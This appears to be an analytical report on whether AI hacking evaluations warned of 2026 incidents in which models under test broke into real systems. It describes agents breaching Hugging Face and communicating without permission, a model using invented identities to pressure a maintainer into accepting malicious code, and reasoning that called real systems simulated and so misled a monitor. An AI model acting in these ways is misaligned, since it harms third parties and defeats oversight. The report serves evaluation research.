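Companies can also reduce the burden. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor while handling unsafe ones better. Anthropic lets approved organisations use its models with fewer restrictions, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company has expanded these programmes for biomedical and security work. In 2025, such exemptions were for organisations that already had a relationship with the company and a record of following its rules, so a student or independent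 researcher would have found it much harder to qualify.

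## After the first real cases: looking back at evaluations of hacking ability

Hacking is the first field in which evaluators can compare dangerous capability tests with real cases. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into other organisations' computer systems, so evaluators can now check whether earlier test results gave a warning, and how far in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call this retrospective validation. Their example is flood risk, where analysts can compare a model's predictions with the record of floods.

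The paper draws on a workshop at which 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. Nobody can check such estimates against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the estimates. The experts did not agree on what other evidence should be enough, but they suggested checking one part of an estimate at a time. For example, if an estimate relies on a figure for how much AI improves novice hackers' performance, researchers can compare that figure with the result of a trial.

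They also warned that incident records are hard to use. Sources disagree about how much damage an attack did, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped find them. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to learn what they could have done without it. AI's contribution to the 2026 incidents is mostly clear, because AI agents carried out the attacks without human direction.

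### Hacking tests before the incidents

The UK's AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, making its tests harder as models improved. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that models were already showing sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. Yet test results before 2026 could look reassuring. Meta's tests underestimated GPT-4 Turbo because of poor tools, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scored 0% on a test that required complete attacks. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated the danger as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real attacks in its 2026 edition, including partly autonomous ones by state-level attackers.

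On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, to use in securing their own software. The company said the model was a leap forward both in finding software flaws and in turning them into working attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". However, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, AISI could not tell whether it could attack well-defended systems.

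AISI retested the model a month later, using two simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending the earlier trend would have expected a model this good at exploitation in about November 2026, after the summer's incidents.

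Some testers had seen no such jump. Epoch AI explains that these testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that many of the available tests were too easy to distinguish between the best models. The gap became clear once testers had the April version and harder benchmarks. A developer who relied on the first results could have concluded that the model was not a major advance.

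The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. CSIS notes that earlier AI systems in a US government competition also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

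### The incidents

Three organisations reported incidents in July and August 2026. All the incidents happened during hacking tests in which the testers had turned off some or all of the usual safeguards, as is common when measuring a model's full ability.

| Organisation | Models involved | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data | Security alert on 19 July |
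| Anthropic | An early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Models gained access to outside systems in four incidents | Searches of old test records |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents acted against real people and organisations, but the most serious attempts failed | Security alert on 28 July |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on difficult test questions searched other companies' systems for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own missing safeguards. It had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests.

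In Anthropic's tests, the instructions wrongly described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the outside systems simulated in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss strong evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

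AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

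The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic count as positive examples because they show, independently of any test score, that the models could break into at least some real systems. The AISI incident is clear evidence that a model would attack real people, but weaker evidence of ability, since the model's most serious attempts failed.

### What the tests had indicated

Earlier tests had at least correctly flagged the best-known of these models as capable of dangerous hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking. OpenAI had explained in June that it was restricting the model's first release under a temporary arrangement with the US government.

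It is harder to say whether the tests got the level of danger right. OpenAI had rated Sol below "Critical", and agents broke into Hugging Face within days of the system card's publication. But the unreleased research model, which the card did not cover, did most of the damage. Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into public view, which is serious but does not prove that Sol's rating was wrong.

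Irregular's outside test of Sol, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, had found little new. It reported low success rates on current, commonly used systems and said that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws. A low success rate can still be dangerous when there are many attempts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared information without permission. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and worked independently, there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. The agents also built on one another's discoveries, which a test of agents working alone would not measure.

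The test that OpenAI was running shows that scores can also mislead by understating an agent's hacking ability. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly answered 198 of the 898 questions, and some questions may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the questions that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Failing one of them would have counted as a limit to an agent's hacking ability. Yet some of the agents working on them were breaking into a real company, which OpenAI says did not improve their scores.

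Evaluators were surprised mainly by how the models behaved. AISI says the models acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic says its checks before release did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

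There had been warnings about behaviour, though. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR's June progress report (2026) included breaking out of test environments and getting around safeguards among its categories of overreach. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's own system card said that Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI staff had also seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders who later handled a related security problem did not know how significant this was.

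A hacking score measures a model's ability to attack, while a record of overreach indicates its tendency to do so. The incidents required both, and no test result combined the two into a forecast of what happened. Evaluators who judged only the hacking tests would say that the tests gave a warning, but those who wanted to know whether the tests were safe to run would disagree.

### How early, and how many false alarms

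The earliest known case dates from January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test, though Anthropic did not find it until August. The case occurred more than two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, so by that measure the restriction came late. However, breaking into one real system does not require everything Mythos Preview could do, and may take little skill if the system is weakly defended. How early or late the restriction came therefore depends on what counts as a case, which nobody defined beforehand.

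Six models appear in the incidents. Even if earlier tests had flagged all six, the sensitivity of those tests could still be as low as 61%. Published ratings also do not show that the tests flagged the two unreleased research models. Because the six models come from only two companies, they provide less information than six unrelated models would.

False alarms are even harder to count. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High", including the small and cheap ones, but the published accounts link only Sol to an incident. The other two ratings may still be correct, because a model can have the ability without using it or having the chance to. A correct alarm can also look false afterwards if it prompts a company to restrict the model or add safeguards that prevent a catastrophe. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that Anthropic was exaggerating because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos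 Preview on many tests without causing a catastrophe.

Five of the seven models in AISI's exercise took no unsanctioned action, but they are not reliable negatives either, because they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

### Running existing alarms on the new cases

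Anthropic did a more direct retrospective validation by running records of three of its incidents through monitoring systems it had built for other purposes. These systems detect dangerous actions rather than measure ability, but checking them raises the same questions about sensitivity and false alarms.

| Alarm | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Caught | Caught | Caught |
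| Check on each action before it happens | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Later review of records | Probably missed (flags about 1%) | Caught (flags about 50%) | Caught, but only because the model noted the harm |

The hacking filters caught all three incidents, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have stopped a harmless exercise just as quickly. Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they flag so much, as the WHO's cholera definition does.

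The later review would probably have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, and the AI model doing the review accepted this. When Anthropic showed the model only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Without a real case, Anthropic might not have discovered this weakness.

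OpenAI did a similar check and found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But investigators had used lessons from the incident to help the monitors catch more of this behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the monitors that existed in July would have done. Health officials face the same problem when they test a case definition on the patients they used to develop it.

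Anthropic also turned the incidents into new tests. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The exercise seems to detect the behaviour, but Mythos 5's conduct helped to inspire it, so a high rate for that model is to be expected. Opus 4.7 is a better check. It had attacked a real company, and Anthropic reports no such incident with Opus 5, yet Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 22% of runs, fewer than Opus 5. Anthropic is cautious about using these tests to rank its models.

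The results were different when Anthropic tested models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released or restricted Claude models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This version served as a positive example, with the usual limits of a spiked sample. Without it, nobody could have told whether the eight models were safe or the test could not detect the problem.

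All the new tests are simulations, so a model that treats them as simulations is correct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should not dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that it was in a simulation. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

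### A few cases, found by people who were looking

These incidents may be a poor sample. They all come from organisations that kept detailed records, examined them and published what they found. All involve hacking tests with safeguards removed, and several involve impossible or faulty tasks. Models may have done similar things elsewhere without anyone noticing, and the tests might have given less warning of those cases. The incidents also can't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

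The cases within each organisation are not independent either. At AISI, one agent left material that later agents found and used, so the ten runs with unsanctioned actions amount to fewer than ten independent events. Four of Anthropic's seven runs repeated the same exercise with the same model and target.

Wider searches answer part of the objection. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, using an AI model to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This second search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. If the four were a fair sample, finding all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of such cases. The search's designers also knew about the four in advance. AISI has searched about 40,000 old test records, according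 to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Independent investigators have seen less. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their work did not cover earlier incidents during training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, according to a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026). METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. That would make the next sample of incidents depend less on what each company happens to notice, but the sample would still leave out people who misuse models in secret.

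The objection is strong against any attempt to calculate a sensitivity or an incident rate from these cases, but much weaker against findings about particular weaknesses. Even one unusual incident is enough to show that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, or that a failed test question can hide a successful attack.

### Capabilities that still have no case

Hacking tests have an advantage over tests in other fields because they can produce a real case themselves. A hacking exercise uses the same kind of computers and software as a real attack, so a model can move from one to the other without help, and this has happened. A model answering questions about virology cannot accidentally make a virus, and CSIS points out that nuclear weapons require facilities and material that AI cannot supply. Evaluators in those fields are therefore unlikely to get their first positive example as a by-product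 of testing.

The accuracy of hacking tests is also weak evidence about the accuracy of biology tests. If hacking tests correctly flagged Mythos 5, that is no evidence that a virology quiz would flag a model able to guide a novice through laboratory work. Hacking tests are much closer to real hacking than a virology quiz is to laboratory work, and the Active Site trial left the link between virology scores and laboratory work uncertain.

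Some of the failures could happen in any field. Testers can use an outdated version of a model, rely on tests that no longer distinguish between the best models, or measure one agent when the danger comes from many. They can also keep relying on a safety judgement after the models have changed, as AISI did with internet access. Evaluators in biology can check for all of these problems now, before a real case occurs.
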